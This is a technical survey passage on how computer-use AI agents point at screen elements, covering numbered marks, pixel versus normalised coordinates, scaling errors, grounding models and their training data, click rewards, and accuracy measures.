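Suppose the same 24-pixel Save icon has other icons 8 pixels away on either side, and the harness shrinks the screenshot to a third of its width and height before sending it to the model. If a number must be at least 10 pixels high in the smaller image to be legible, the label must be 30 pixels high on the original screen, which is taller than the icon.

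Every position for this label has a drawback. The label hides the floppy disk if it sits on top of the icon, and it covers a neighbouring icon if it sits to the left or right. If it sits above or below, it may run into another row of controls, and the model has to work out which icon it belongs to. Drawing the marks at full resolution and sending an enlarged part of the screen would help, but the software would first need to know which part to enlarge.

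These problems occur in tests on real programs. *ProSoftArena* reports that labels can cover adjacent elements when controls are tiny and tightly packed, and that the accessibility tree is a better choice there. Marks work well on toolbars full of icons if there is enough space between them, because the model can see what each icon looks like. In one failed task, GPT-4o correctly planned to select the polygon tool but gave the numbers of the nearby ellipse, rectangle and hexagon tools.

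Marks even lowered performance in art and design programs, which have particularly dense interfaces. GPT-5 completed 43.6% of the basic tasks in Photoshop and Illustrator from a plain screenshot but 28.8% from a marked one. Part of the reason may be that the marks hid some icons. Another possible reason is that many of these tasks involve the canvas, where the agent has to specify a position and numbered elements are little use.

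The simplest remedy for hidden icons is to send the original screenshot as well. With both images, Qwen2.5-VL completed 21.1% of the basic Illustrator tasks. Its score fell to 5.3% when the researchers added the full accessibility tree, perhaps because the model had too much to process. These percentages would fit four successes and one success out of 19 tasks, so they are weak evidence about which combination of inputs works best.

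Drawing fewer marks also avoids the clutter. *Beyond Binary* (2026) describes a system that judges possible actions by marking each proposed click on its own copy of the screenshot. The mark is a single red circle with a radius of 25 pixels, which would leave the Save icon visible inside it, and the model would have no numbers to confuse. But this kind of mark is only useful for checking a click, so another part of the agent must first propose the point.

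## Predicting a point on the screen

In coordinate-level control, the model outputs a position on the screenshot, and the harness moves the mouse there. The agent can click anything on the display, including places that a tree or a detector misses. For some time, however, general-purpose models could not give positions reliably. Software blogger Simon Willison noted in October 2024 that the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could give coordinates on a screenshot, which earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not.

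### One click, step by step

Suppose that an agent has to click the 24-pixel Save icon from the earlier example, whose centre is at (3024, 76) on a 4K screen. A typical click goes through five steps:

1. The harness takes a screenshot of 3840 by 2160 pixels and shrinks it to 1280 by 720, the default size that Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) suggests for most uses. The icon is now 8 pixels wide, and its centre is at about (1008, 25).
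2. The model's image encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its contents.
3. The model converts these lists into the same form as its text tokens and processes them together with the instruction.
4. The model writes its answer as text, one token at a time, for example `click(1008, 25)`.
5. The harness reads the two numbers, multiplies each by 3 and clicks at (3024, 75), one pixel above the exact centre.

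*GoClick* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes the middle three steps for a small grounding model that can run on a phone. In the last step, the harness multiplies x by the screen width divided by the image width, and y by the screen height divided by the image height.

Patch sizes vary between models. With patches of 28 by 28 pixels, the shrunken screenshot becomes a grid of about 46 by 26, and each patch covers 84 by 84 pixels of the original screen. The icon has a twelfth of a patch's area, but it happens to lie where four patches meet, so no patch contains all of it. To write 1008, the model has to combine the position of each patch with finer information about what is inside it.

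Shrinking the screenshot too far removes that finer information. Anthropic advises against going below 960 by 540, and notes that a 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K screen becomes about 5 pixels wide at 1280 by 720. The company also recommends putting the instruction before the image, so the model can process the screenshot in light of what it has to find.

### Pixels and normalised coordinates

The numbers in this example are absolute coordinates, which count pixels in a particular image. Many models use normalised coordinates instead, which place every image on the same scale, often from 0 to 1000. For a screen of width W and height H, the conversion is

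xₙ = 1000 · x / W and yₙ = 1000 · y / H

The centre of the Save icon is at 787.5 across and 35.2 down on this scale, which rounds to (788, 35). Converting the rounded values back to pixels gives about (3026, 76), which is still on the icon.

One unit spans 3.84 pixels horizontally and 2.16 pixels vertically on the 4K screen, so rounding moves the click by less than 2 pixels along either axis. Any whole number from 785 to 790 for x and from 30 to 40 for y lands on the icon, so 66 coordinate pairs are correct. Rounding matters only when a target is a few pixels wide.

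Normalised coordinates stay the same when the harness resizes the screenshot, as long as it scales the whole image, whether or not the proportions change. To convert them into a position on the real screen, the harness needs only the size of that screen. With absolute coordinates, it also needs the size of the image that the model received.

### When the units do not match

If the model outputs (788, 35) on the normalised scale and the harness reads these numbers as pixels, the click lands 2,236 pixels to the left of the icon, more than half the width of the screen. The model may have located the icon correctly, and the error can't be detected from its output because (788, 35) is also a valid pixel position. The opposite mistake is easier to catch. If the harness treats the pixel position (3024, 76) as normalised, it gets an x of about 11,612, far off the screen.

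A harness can also fail to scale the answer back up. It would then click at (1008, 25), which is 2,016 pixels too far left. The offset grows with distance from the top-left corner, although Anthropic describes it as consistent. A click meant for a button at (30, 30) would land at (10, 10), which might still be inside the button if it is large. A developer who tests only that corner of the screen could miss the fault. A similar error can occur on Macs, where screenshots often have twice the resolution of the coordinates that the mouse uses.

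Sometimes the resizing happens without the developer's knowledge. For the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic's servers shrink any image with a side longer than 1,568 pixels or more than 1.15 million pixels in total. A full 4K screenshot is reduced to roughly 1430 by 804, but the harness still treats the model's coordinates as positions in the original image. Anthropic calls this mismatch the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions and advises developers to shrink the image themselves.

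According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation, the current version of the tool removes one way of making this mistake. Earlier versions let developers declare a display size separately from the screenshot, and the two sizes could differ. Now coordinates are always in pixels of the screenshot that the harness sends, and a request that declares a separate size returns an error. A harness that shrinks its screenshots still has to scale the coordinates back up.

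Models can also confuse the units themselves. *AutoGUI-v2* (2026), a test of how well models understand the functions of an interface, includes an answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro about a menu in the image editor GIMP. In its reasoning, the model put the left and right edges of a menu item at 63 and 455 in pixels, and correctly converted them to 33 and 237 on the normalised scale. Its final answer had normalised values for the top and bottom edges but 65 and 455 for the left and right, which are almost exactly the pixel values. A click at the centre of that box would land about 44 pixels to the right of the item. (The model had also chosen the wrong item, according to *AutoGUI-v2*.)

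The researchers inspected 30 of Gemini's failures on single elements and found that the model could identify the target in its reasoning but gave the wrong coordinates. They attributed 90% of the failures to incorrect reasoning, often long and useless calculations about the edges of the box, and 10% to misunderstanding what the element did.

### Conventions in 2026

Models use different conventions, so researchers who compare them often write a separate prompt for each. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies privacy in GUI agents and has models locate click targets on Android screenshots. *JARVISGUI* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that span phones and computers. The table gives examples from these two papers' prompts and from *AutoGUI-v2*.

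| Model | Coordinates in the prompt | Form of answer | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | A frame of 705 by 1567 | Point | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 to 999 on each axis | Box, x first | *AutoGUI-v2* |
| GUI-Owl | Actual pixels of the screenshot | Point | Wang and colleagues; *JARVISGUI* |
| UI-TARS | Actual pixels of the screenshot | Point | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL | A screen of "1000x1000" | Point | *JARVISGUI* |
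| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 to 1000 on each axis | Box, y first | *AutoGUI-v2* |

The Qwen3-VL prompt describes the screen as 1000 by 1000 pixels whatever its real size, so the model can treat normalised coordinates as if they were pixels. Wang and colleagues likewise use a 1000 by 1000 frame for every model other than Claude, GUI-Owl and UI-TARS.

Their frame for Claude probably comes from the size limits above. A phone screenshot of 1080 by 2400 pixels, a common size, shrinks to about 705 by 1568 when its longer side has to fit within 1568 pixels. The frame would then match the image that the model processes, but it would be wrong for screenshots with other proportions.

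The order of the numbers also matters. Gemini's boxes list the vertical position first. If a harness read the Save icon's point in that order, (35, 788), as x followed by y, it would click at about (134, 1702), near the lower left corner of the screen.

These differences make some comparisons between models hard to interpret. On questions about regions of the screen, *AutoGUI-v2* found that the centre of Claude Sonnet 4.5's box fell inside the target 48.6% of the time, compared with 84.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Claude had to answer on a scale of 0 to 999, although Anthropic's own tool uses pixels. *AutoGUI-v2* describes its prompts as tuned for performance, so the scale may have made little difference, but it could still explain part of the gap.

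### Writing a position as text

Most of these models produce coordinates in the same way as any other text. Li and colleagues train GoClick to reduce the loss

L = −log p(o | I, t)

where I is the screenshot, t is the instruction and o is the correct answer written out as text. The letter p stands for the probability that the model gives to that answer. The loss is low when the model considers the correct text likely, and this has little to do with how far a wrong answer is from the target.

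Suppose that the correct x is 788 and that the model writes one digit per token. If it gives the first digit, 7, a probability of 0.6, that digit adds about 0.51 to the loss. The loss is the same whether the rest of the probability goes to 8 or to 1, although 888 would put the click 384 pixels away and 188 would put it 2,304 pixels away. Giving the last digit a probability of 0.6 would also add about 0.51, even though an answer of 789 would miss by less than 4 pixels.

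The other difficulty is that a button has many correct points. Any of the 66 whole-number points on the Save icon would work, but a training example usually gives only one, such as (788, 35). The loss then penalises the model for preferring (786, 37), which would press the same button. In *V2P*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue both that this method treats coordinates like ordinary words with no spatial meaning and that a single correct point does not fit the way people use buttons.

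Models can still learn a great deal about space despite this loss, since training includes many targets in nearby positions. Li and colleagues trained six models on the same 3.8 million examples. Their hit accuracy on ScreenSpot, a test with phone, desktop and web screenshots, ranged from 21.9% to 82.5%. GoClick's larger version, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 78.5%, while a model ten times its size scored 51.4%. The output format cannot explain these differences, because all the models wrote coordinates as text.

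Drawing a coordinate grid over the screenshots does not seem to help much either. Anthropic tried it and found no reliable gain. Developers can also change the training so that it rewards any point inside the target, which addresses both problems without a new output format.

### Predicting a box

A model can give the target's bounding box instead of a point, and the harness then clicks the centre of the box. A box takes four numbers instead of two, so the answer is longer and there are more chances for error. But some errors cancel out. If the model puts the left edge 10 pixels too far left and the right edge 10 pixels too far right, the centre does not move.

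Researchers often measure the quality of a box by intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box with the same centre as the Save icon but twice its width and height would have an IoU of only 25%, but a click at its centre would still land at the centre of the icon.

This helps explain some odd-looking results in *AutoGUI-v2*. On its questions about regions such as toolbars and sidebars, Qwen3-VL-32B had an IoU of only 23.3%, but the centre of its box was inside the target 84.4% of the time. The corresponding figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 20.5% and 77.6%. Drawing an accurate box is much harder than finding a usable place to click, and an agent that only has to press a button doesn't need an accurate box.

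The two models also made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini tended to find roughly the right area and then draw a box that was too loose or badly shifted. Qwen3-VL more often drew a tight box around the wrong thing. More precise boxes would help Gemini, but Qwen3-VL would first need to choose better targets.

It is unclear from these scores whether boxes or points are better for clicking. UI-TARS-1.5 and UGround, which both give points, hit 75.8% and 64.7% of the regions, while OS-Atlas, which gives boxes, hit 56.3%. These models were trained differently, so the form of the answer may have had little to do with their ranking. A box is more useful when the harness needs the target's size as well as its position.

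### Selecting a patch by attention

GUI-Actor avoids writing coordinates altogether. As Chen and colleagues explain, the model produces a special token that stands for the action, and then compares it with every patch of the screenshot. If patch i gets a score αᵢ, its share of the attention is

aᵢ = exp(αᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ)

The shares add up to 1 and form a heat map over the screen, and the click goes where the attention is highest. During training, GUI-Actor treats the patches on the target as equally correct, so it can accept many positions on a large button. A second, lightweight model then reranks the highest peaks.

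According to Chen and colleagues, GUI-Actor still has two weaknesses. Its training does not do enough to keep attention away from the background, so an eye-catching but irrelevant part of the screen can draw the click. It also treats the edges of a button as equal to the middle, so clicks can just miss the button.

V2P (Valley-to-Peak) changes the training in two ways. To reduce attention to the background, it includes in the loss the total share of attention on patches that do not touch the target. To favour the middle of the target, it replaces the equal labels with a bell-shaped distribution that peaks at the centre and is wider for larger elements. V2P does not need GUI-Actor's second model.

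Chen and colleagues trained a V2P model with 7 billion parameters on about a million screenshots. It scored 92.3% on ScreenSpot-v2, a revised version of ScreenSpot, and 50.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the best competing GUI model they name, GUI-G²-7B, scored 47.5%. They also say GUI-Actor generalises better than earlier models that predict coordinates.

A gain of three percentage points is modest, and some of it may not come from the attention method, because the models also differed in their training. A fair test would train the same model on the same examples with each kind of output. V2P also hit only 25.8% of the icons on ScreenSpot-Pro. GPT-5.5 later did much better on the whole test with written coordinates, which suggests that text output was not what limited the earlier models.

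Patches also make small targets hard to hit. The Save icon lies where four 28-pixel patches meet, so a click at the centre of any one of them would miss. The upper left patch, for example, has its centre at (994, 14) in the shrunken image, or (2982, 42) on the real screen, 30 pixels to the left of the icon. A system could average the centres of several neighbouring patches. Weighting these four equally would give (3024, 84), which is on the icon. Without averaging, the system needs smaller patches or a larger image. A model that writes digits can specify a position inside a patch, although that position may be inaccurate.

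### Positions that no element describes

Coordinates are most useful when the agent must act at a particular point within an element, such as a text field, a slider or a canvas. An identifier or a numbered mark refers to the whole element and doesn't specify where in it to act.

**Placing a cursor between two letters.** Clicking anywhere between the middle of one letter and the middle of the next usually puts the cursor between them. If the letters are 8 pixels wide on a 4K screen, so is the target, which is a third of the width of the Save icon. That is about two units on a scale of 0 to 1000, and less than 3 pixels in a screenshot that the harness has shrunk to 1280 by 720. Between two narrow letters, as in the middle of "fill", there may be only one correct value for x.

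The agent can place the cursor more easily with the keyboard, by clicking anywhere on the line, pressing Home and then pressing the right arrow key as many times as needed. It has to count the letters correctly, because a miscount leaves the cursor one or more letters away from the target. Anthropic recommends keyboard shortcuts for some controls that are hard to operate with the mouse, including scrollbars and dropdown menus.

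**Dragging a slider part of the way.** Suppose that a volume slider runs from x = 1000 to x = 1600, is currently at 20%, and needs to be at 65%. The agent has to drag the handle from x = 1120 to x = 1390. It can see the handle, but there may be nothing at all to see at 1390, so it must calculate the end point from the two ends of the track:

1000 + 0.65 × (1600 − 1000) = 1390

Each percentage point on the slider is 6 pixels wide, so one normalised unit covers about 0.64 of a percentage point. That is precise enough for setting the volume but not for a slider with a thousand settings. In many programs, an error at the start of the drag also shifts where the handle ends up. If the agent grabs the handle 6 pixels to the right of its centre and releases the mouse at 1390, the handle's centre stops at 1384, or 64%.

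A bounding box is useful here because it gives both ends of the track, from which ordinary software can calculate where to click. Clicking the centre of the box would set many sliders to 50%. The usual instructions for grounding models can also make sliders harder to set. In *JARVISGUI*, the GUI-Owl prompt instructs the model to click the centre of elements, and the planner is not allowed to mention positions when describing a target to the grounding model. Its description could include "the volume slider" but not "65% of the way along".

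**Drawing on a canvas.** With Anthropic's tool, an agent can draw a straight line in a single drag action. For a curve, it can press the mouse button, move through a series of points and release the button. It could approximate a circle with a radius of 200 pixels to within 2 pixels by drawing 24 short straight lines. This would take 27 actions: one to reach the starting point, one to press the button, 24 to move around the circle and one to release the button.

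Most of this work is geometry, because once the agent has chosen a centre and a radius, it can calculate every point without recognising anything in the image. If it works in normalised units, however, it also has to correct for the shape of the screen. Otherwise, on a 4K screen, a circle 100 units in diameter comes out as an ellipse 384 pixels wide and 216 pixels high.

The accuracy an agent needs depends on the drawing. If it draws a house on an empty canvas and every point is 20 pixels too far to the right, the house looks the same. If it has to connect a line to a box already in a diagram, the same error could leave a gap or attach the line to the wrong shape.

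## How models learned to point

A model learns to output clicks such as `click(1008, 25)` from examples that pair descriptions of elements with their positions. Having people mark millions of buttons on screenshots would be slow and expensive, so most developers have taken the positions from element trees, which already record where each button is. Many agents that see only screenshots were therefore trained on the same structured data that other agents read at every step.

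### From a web page to a training example

A browser has both a picture of a page and its DOM, so it can supply a question and the answer together. Suppose that a clothing shop's page has a heart-shaped button for saving a shirt to a list of favourites. Software can turn the button into a training example as follows:

1. It opens the page in a browser and takes a screenshot.
2. It asks the browser for the button's bounding box, which runs from x = 620 to 660 and from y = 410 to 450.
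3. It writes an instruction from text in the page's code, such as "Add to favourites".
4. It calculates the answer, often the centre of the box, which is (640, 430).
5. It gives the model the screenshot and the instruction, and adjusts the model to make "(640, 430)" a more likely answer.

In *CogAgent*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2023) obtained 140 million question-and-answer pairs from 400,000 screenshots of web pages, or about 350 examples per screenshot.

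The instruction is harder to produce than the position. For SeeClick, Cheng and colleagues used elements that had visible text or a "title" attribute, the text that appears when the mouse hovers over an element, so they had no examples of icons with neither.

Gou and colleagues tried to cover more of the ways people refer to elements. Someone might describe the heart icon by its appearance ("the hollow heart"), its position ("the button below the striped shirt") or its function ("save this shirt for later"). They took some descriptions from the HTML and had a vision model write others from an image of the element. They used fixed rules to generate descriptions of position from the bounding boxes and the DOM structure.

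### The early screenshot models

The results in this part are from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have far surpassed them.

Shaw, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *From Pixels to UI Actions*, used web page code less directly. They started from Pix2Struct, a model trained to write simplified HTML for screenshots with some areas covered. This task gives a model practice in reading text and recognising the parts of a page, but doesn't involve clicking. They then trained the model to imitate people, using a collection of about 1.3 million demonstrations of MiniWoB++ tasks.

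The resulting agent, Pix2Act, could click, drag, scroll and press keys. It chose each position from a grid of 32 by 32 cells. On the small MiniWoB++ pages, a cell measured about 5 by 7 pixels, but the same grid on a 4K screen would have cells of 120 by 68 pixels.

With imitation alone, the agent averaged 66.5 out of 100 across 59 tasks, compared with 17.1 for a version that had skipped Pix2Struct's training on HTML. The researchers then had software try many sequences of actions and added the successful ones to the training data. Two rounds of this raised the score to 96.2, which was better than human crowdworkers and about as good as the best earlier agent with access to the DOM. This step required tasks that software could reset and score automatically, which is rarely possible on real websites.

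CogAgent had 18 billion parameters, compared with Pix2Act's 282 million. It learned to give the coordinates of a box around a given element, on a scale from 0 to 999, and to write the HTML for a given area. It also had a second image encoder for screenshots of 1120 by 1120 pixels, because small text is illegible at the 224 by 224 pixels that many vision models then used.

On the *Mind2Web* tasks, CogAgent got 58.2% of steps right from screenshots, while a language model with 70 billion parameters got 54.4% from HTML. However, both models chose their targets from a list of candidate elements supplied by other software, so the result shows that CogAgent could understand a page from its image but gives little evidence of how well it could point without such a list. Hong and colleagues listed imprecise coordinates as a shortcoming. A separate experiment gives better evidence that the training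 data helped, since adding the web pages and other grounding examples raised the share of correct steps from 41.4% to 54.2%.

To build SeeClick, Cheng and colleagues gathered about 300,000 web pages, added data from phone apps and ordinary photographs, and trained an existing model, Qwen-VL, on a million examples. SeeClick gave positions as fractions of the screen's width and height, as in "click (0.49, 0.40)". On ScreenSpot, a more direct test of pointing, it hit 53.4% of the targets, compared with 5.2% for Qwen-VL before this training and 47.4% for CogAgent.

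Icons remained difficult. SeeClick hit 72.2% of text targets on desktop screens but only 30.0% of icons and other controls without text. Low resolution may have contributed, because SeeClick shrank every screenshot to 448 by 448 pixels. At that size, the 24-pixel Save icon on a 4K screen would be less than 3 pixels wide.

UGround used more data and larger images. Gou and colleagues trained it on 10 million elements from 1.3 million screenshots, with 90% of the elements from their web pipeline. It accepted landscape images of up to 1344 by 1344 pixels and gave locations as pixel coordinates. It scored 73.3% on ScreenSpot. A later version, trained on the same data mixture but built on a newer base model of similar size, scored 86.3%. Much of the progress in pointing therefore came from better general vision models, as well as from the labels.

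UGround relied on a general model such as GPT-4o for planning. This arrangement made sense in 2024, when GPT-4o alone hit only 18.3% of ScreenSpot targets.

### Planning and pointing in one model

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could both plan a task and give the coordinates to click. It worked from screenshots and could move the mouse, click and type. Anthropic disclosed much less about the training data than the academic groups had. It said it had trained Claude to count the pixels between the cursor and its target, and that the training had used only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. The model completed 14.9% of the *OSWORLD* tasks from screenshots, which is low by 2026 standards but was about twice the score of the next best system at the time.

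OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent followed in January 2025 as the model behind Operator, a product that carried out tasks in a web browser. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes Operator as combining GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The agent also used a mouse and keyboard, and OpenAI reported that it scored 38.1% on *OSWORLD*.

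*UI-TARS* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, appeared in the same month and gave much more detail. It describes a "native agent model", in which a single model, rather than a framework connecting several, learns to recognise elements, reason about the task and choose actions. The actions have a common format across platforms. The training data included descriptions of elements, recorded sequences of actions and the model's own attempts at tasks. The largest version, with 72 billion parameters, completed 24.6% of the *OSWORLD* tasks within 50 steps.

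These scores measure planning and pointing together, so they don't show how much either skill improved. A model that learns both can still point well. *GroundGUI* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists ScreenSpot-Pro scores of 38.1% for the 72-billion-parameter UI-TARS, which learned both skills, and 34.5% for a UGround model of the same size that only points.

### Rewards for a click

Ordinary training treats only one point on a button as correct, but with reinforcement learning, developers can reward any successful click. The simplest reward is

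R = 1 if the point lies inside the target's bounding box, and R = 0 otherwise

This reward matches hit accuracy exactly, and it doesn't require the model to aim for the centre.

To learn from it, the model makes several attempts at the same target. In the method that Xie and colleagues use for GroundGUI, software compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1 / (G − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

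Here G is the number of attempts and Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts hit the target, each hit has an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each miss has an advantage of −2/7, or about −0.29.

If all eight attempts miss, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This happens often with difficult targets. A model that hits a small icon 5% of the time will miss it eight times in a row about 66% of the time.

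GUI-G², a grounding model with 7 billion parameters, uses a smoother reward based on a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. For a target with its centre at (x₀, y₀), the reward for a point has the form

R = exp(−(x − x₀)² / 2σ₁² − (y − y₀)² / 2σ₂²)

The values σ₁ and σ₂ set how quickly the reward falls off horizontally and vertically, and they grow with the width and height of the element. If they are half the element's width and height, they are both 12 pixels for the Save icon. The two rewards for a click at the right height are then as follows:

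| Horizontal distance from the icon's centre | Hit-or-miss reward | Gaussian reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 1 | 1.00 |
| 6 pixels | 1 | 0.88 |
| 12 pixels (the icon's edge) | 1 | 0.61 |
| 24 pixels | 0 | 0.14 |
| 48 pixels | 0 | 0.0003 |

The Gaussian reward trains the model to aim for an element's centre, and it scores a near miss higher than a slightly worse one. However, it gives almost no guidance when every attempt lands far away, for example on the wrong toolbar. It also penalises clicks near the element's edge that would have worked.

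In results compiled by Xie and colleagues, GUI-G² scores 47.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 93.3% on the easier ScreenSpot-v2. GTA1-7B, trained with a hit-or-miss reward, scores 50.1% and 92.4%. Neither reward is clearly better on this evidence, and the models also differed in their starting points and training data.

### Checking the labels

Element trees contain mistakes. A bounding box may be in the wrong place or belong to an element that isn't visible, and a model trained on it learns to click there. GroundGUI is an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers put much of their effort into removing such examples.

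Xie and colleagues collected boxes from accessibility trees on desktop computers, the DOM on web pages and XML layout files on Android. Where the boxes were unreliable, they ran OmniParser V2 on the screenshot and discarded any box from the tree whose intersection over union with OmniParser's box was below 0.5.

This limit is strict for small icons. If the tree places a 24-by-24-pixel icon 9 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 360 of their combined 792 pixels, an overlap of 45%, and the filter discards the example. The same error on a button 300 pixels wide leaves an overlap of 94%. The filter could also remove a correct box if OmniParser failed to detect the element, which is more likely for unusual icons.

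Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, then wrote instructions for the remaining elements, and another model checked that each instruction matched its target. This produced 284,531 examples. The other 348,838, or 55% of the total, came from tutorial videos and had no tree. For these, one model proposed a position and gave its confidence. If that was below 0.95, Claude Opus 5 tried again, and the researchers dropped the example if Claude's confidence was also too low.

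The dataset also includes instructions that don't match anything on the screen, so the model can learn to decline them. GroundGUI still recognised only 22.2% of such cases in one test, although most of the other models listed recognised either none or 7.4%.

After ordinary training on these examples, Xie and colleagues added two stages. In the first, called self-distillation, a copy of the model (the teacher) receives the screenshot with the correct box highlighted, while the model being trained (the student) receives only the plain screenshot. The student generates an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's, so it gets guidance even when all its attempts would miss. The usual loss treats every wrong digit alike. To partly correct for this, errors in the hundreds digit of a coordinate count three times as much as errors in the units digit.

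Reinforcement learning with the hit-or-miss reward comes next. The table shows average scores on five grounding tests.

| Training after the ordinary stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 68.0 |
| Self-distillation only | 69.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 68.9 |
| More ordinary training, then reinforcement learning | 69.1 |
| Self-distillation, then reinforcement learning | 69.9 |

The combination worked best, but most of the improvement came from the new dataset. On four of the tests, ordinary training on that dataset raised the average from 69.4 to 76.4, and the two extra stages raised it to 77.8. On the fifth, UI-Vision, ordinary training raised the score from 17.5 to 34.3, and the extra stages added 4.0 points, their largest gain on any test. Part of that 4.0-point gain may come from the model's familiarity with the software being tested, because the examples for the extra stages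 came from GroundCUA, a dataset that shares many images with UI-Vision. The researchers removed identical screenshots, but similar ones could remain.

### Choosing fewer examples for a small model

Li and colleagues collected 10.8 million examples to train GoClick, whose smaller version has only 230 million parameters, and found that some of them made the model worse. They removed screens from very old versions of Android, as well as reverse tasks, in which the model received a position and had to describe the element. They then reduced the share of other tasks that did not help.

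The final set had 3.8 million examples, about a third of the original data. GoClick's larger version averaged 75.6% on seven tests when trained on this set, up from 71.6% with the full data, and training took less compute.

One of the harmful sources was a large collection of web pages from the SeeClick project. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers used all of it, probably because too many of the pages were plain text with similar layouts. Software can generate almost unlimited labels from such pages, but these labels give a small model little practice with icons and crowded toolbars. Cheng and colleagues had also included reverse tasks when training SeeClick, so a larger model may handle them better or even benefit from them.

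GoClick hit 74.1% of the ScreenSpot targets, close to the 74.8% that Li and colleagues measured for UGround, a model about 30 times its size. On the same server graphics processor, GoClick took 38 milliseconds to produce the first token of an answer and 4 milliseconds for each further token, while UGround took 1,035 and 28 milliseconds. A ten-token answer would therefore take about 0.07 seconds with GoClick and 1.3 seconds with UGround. Both would be slower on a phone.

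### Labels from tutorial videos

Tutorial videos show people using professional software whose element trees may be poor or unavailable, but the videos lack a record of each click. In *Video2GUI*, Xiong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used AI models to reconstruct that record.

They began with the titles, descriptions and keywords of 500 million YouTube videos. A text classifier reduced these to about 20 million candidates, and a second model selected 4.16 million based on the first minute of each video. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then identified the tasks and individual actions in each video, and the time of each action. To find the position of a click, Gemini used three high-resolution frames, taken half a second before the action, at the moment of the action and half a second after it. The extra frames help because a menu may disappear as soon as someone clicks on it.

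The result was 12.7 million recorded tasks with 124.5 million screenshots. The researchers checked 200 actions by hand and found that more than 95% were accurate. The labeling errors may be concentrated on the small or unfamiliar targets that are hard for Gemini.

Xiaomi's Mimo-VL-7B improved from 41.2% to 56.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro after training on this data and then on a smaller set of cleaner examples. The cleaner examples alone raised its score to 49.3%, so the videos account for about half of the gain. The videos helped less on whole desktop tasks, where the model's success rate on *OSWORLD* rose from 10.4% to 12.3%. Its success rate on phone tasks rose from 23.3% to 31.9%.

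Trees are therefore no longer the only large source of labels. Developers can use a capable enough model to label examples from any program that appears in a video. But they lose the independent record of each element's position, and the new model may inherit the labelling model's mistakes.

### One model or two

A separate grounder is easy to replace. Gou and colleagues kept GPT-4 as the planner and replaced SeeClick with UGround, which raised accuracy on ScreenSpot from 48.8% to 75.6%. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o then raised it to 81.4%, with no further training of the grounder. When a single model does both the planning and the pointing, developers have to retrain that model to improve its pointing, then check that its planning hasn't become worse.

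The drawback is that the planner can pass on only what it puts into words. If its instruction is "click the switch" and the screen shows seven alarms, the grounder has no way to tell which alarm's switch to click. A single model can use the goal, the earlier steps and the screenshot when it chooses the point.

ScreenSpot gives some idea of how much this matters. Gou and colleagues tested grounders with the original human-written instructions and with descriptions that GPT-4o wrote after seeing the instruction and the screenshot. The last three models in the table are the later UGround versions.

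| Grounder | Human-written instructions | GPT-4o's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| SeeClick | 53.4% | 52.3% |
| UGround | 73.3% | 81.4% |
| UGround-V1-2B | 77.7% | 81.5% |
| UGround-V1-7B | 86.3% | 84.0% |
| UGround-V1-72B | 89.4% | 84.5% |

GPT-4o's descriptions helped the original UGround, probably because they turned a vague instruction such as "close" into something easier to see on the screen. The two strongest grounders did better without the descriptions. They could work out more of the instructions themselves, so GPT-4o's mistakes hurt them more than its descriptions helped. A better planner would make fewer mistakes, but grounders will need its descriptions less as they improve.

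A second model also adds computation, because both models have to process the screenshot at every step, but a grounder as small as GoClick adds little. Li and colleagues propose running GoClick on a phone while a large model plans on a server. On recorded web tasks, GPT-4o got 18.2% of steps right when it gave the coordinates itself, 42.3% when it used numbered marks and 50.5% when GoClick did the pointing. On recorded Android tasks from another test, the figures were 19.5%, 39.0% and 42.5%.

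GPT-4o was poor at pointing by 2026 standards, so these gains would not carry over to current planners. GPT-5.5 hits 74.8% of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets by itself, compared with 63.9% for GroundGUI. An agent running on GPT-5.5 would probably miss more often if it left the pointing to GroundGUI. A separate grounder is still useful when the planner points badly and the agent's developers can't retrain it, for example when the planner is a small open model or reads only text.

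## Measuring precision and hitting small targets

Precision means choosing the right element if an agent uses identifiers or marks, and landing inside the element's bounding box if it gives coordinates. Researchers report both as percentages, but these usually can't be used to rank a model that chose 80% of elements correctly above one that hit 75% of its targets.

### Element accuracy and hit accuracy

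Element accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent names the correct element. Random guessing scores much higher on this measure than on hit accuracy. A random guess from a list of 50 elements is right 2% of the time, while a random click on a 4K screen hits the 24-pixel Save icon once in 14,400 attempts on average. An agent choosing from a list also can't miss slightly, because it picks an element rather than a point on the screen.

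Element accuracy also depends on whether researchers count cases where the target is missing from the list. Suppose the list contains the target in 90 of 100 cases and the model picks it in 81. The model's element accuracy is 81% if researchers count all 100 cases, but 90% if they exclude the ten where the target is missing.

The two measures can give different results for the same click. If a button contains a separate text element, an agent that names the text gets no credit under a strict rule, even though clicking the text presses the button. The opposite error can occur when a browser tab contains a small close button. A point on the close button is inside the tab's box and counts as a hit, but clicking there closes the tab instead of selecting it.

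The tasks often differ as well. In *Mind2Web*, the model has to work out the next step from the user's overall goal, so planning errors also lower its element accuracy. Most tests of hit accuracy give the model an instruction for a single click.

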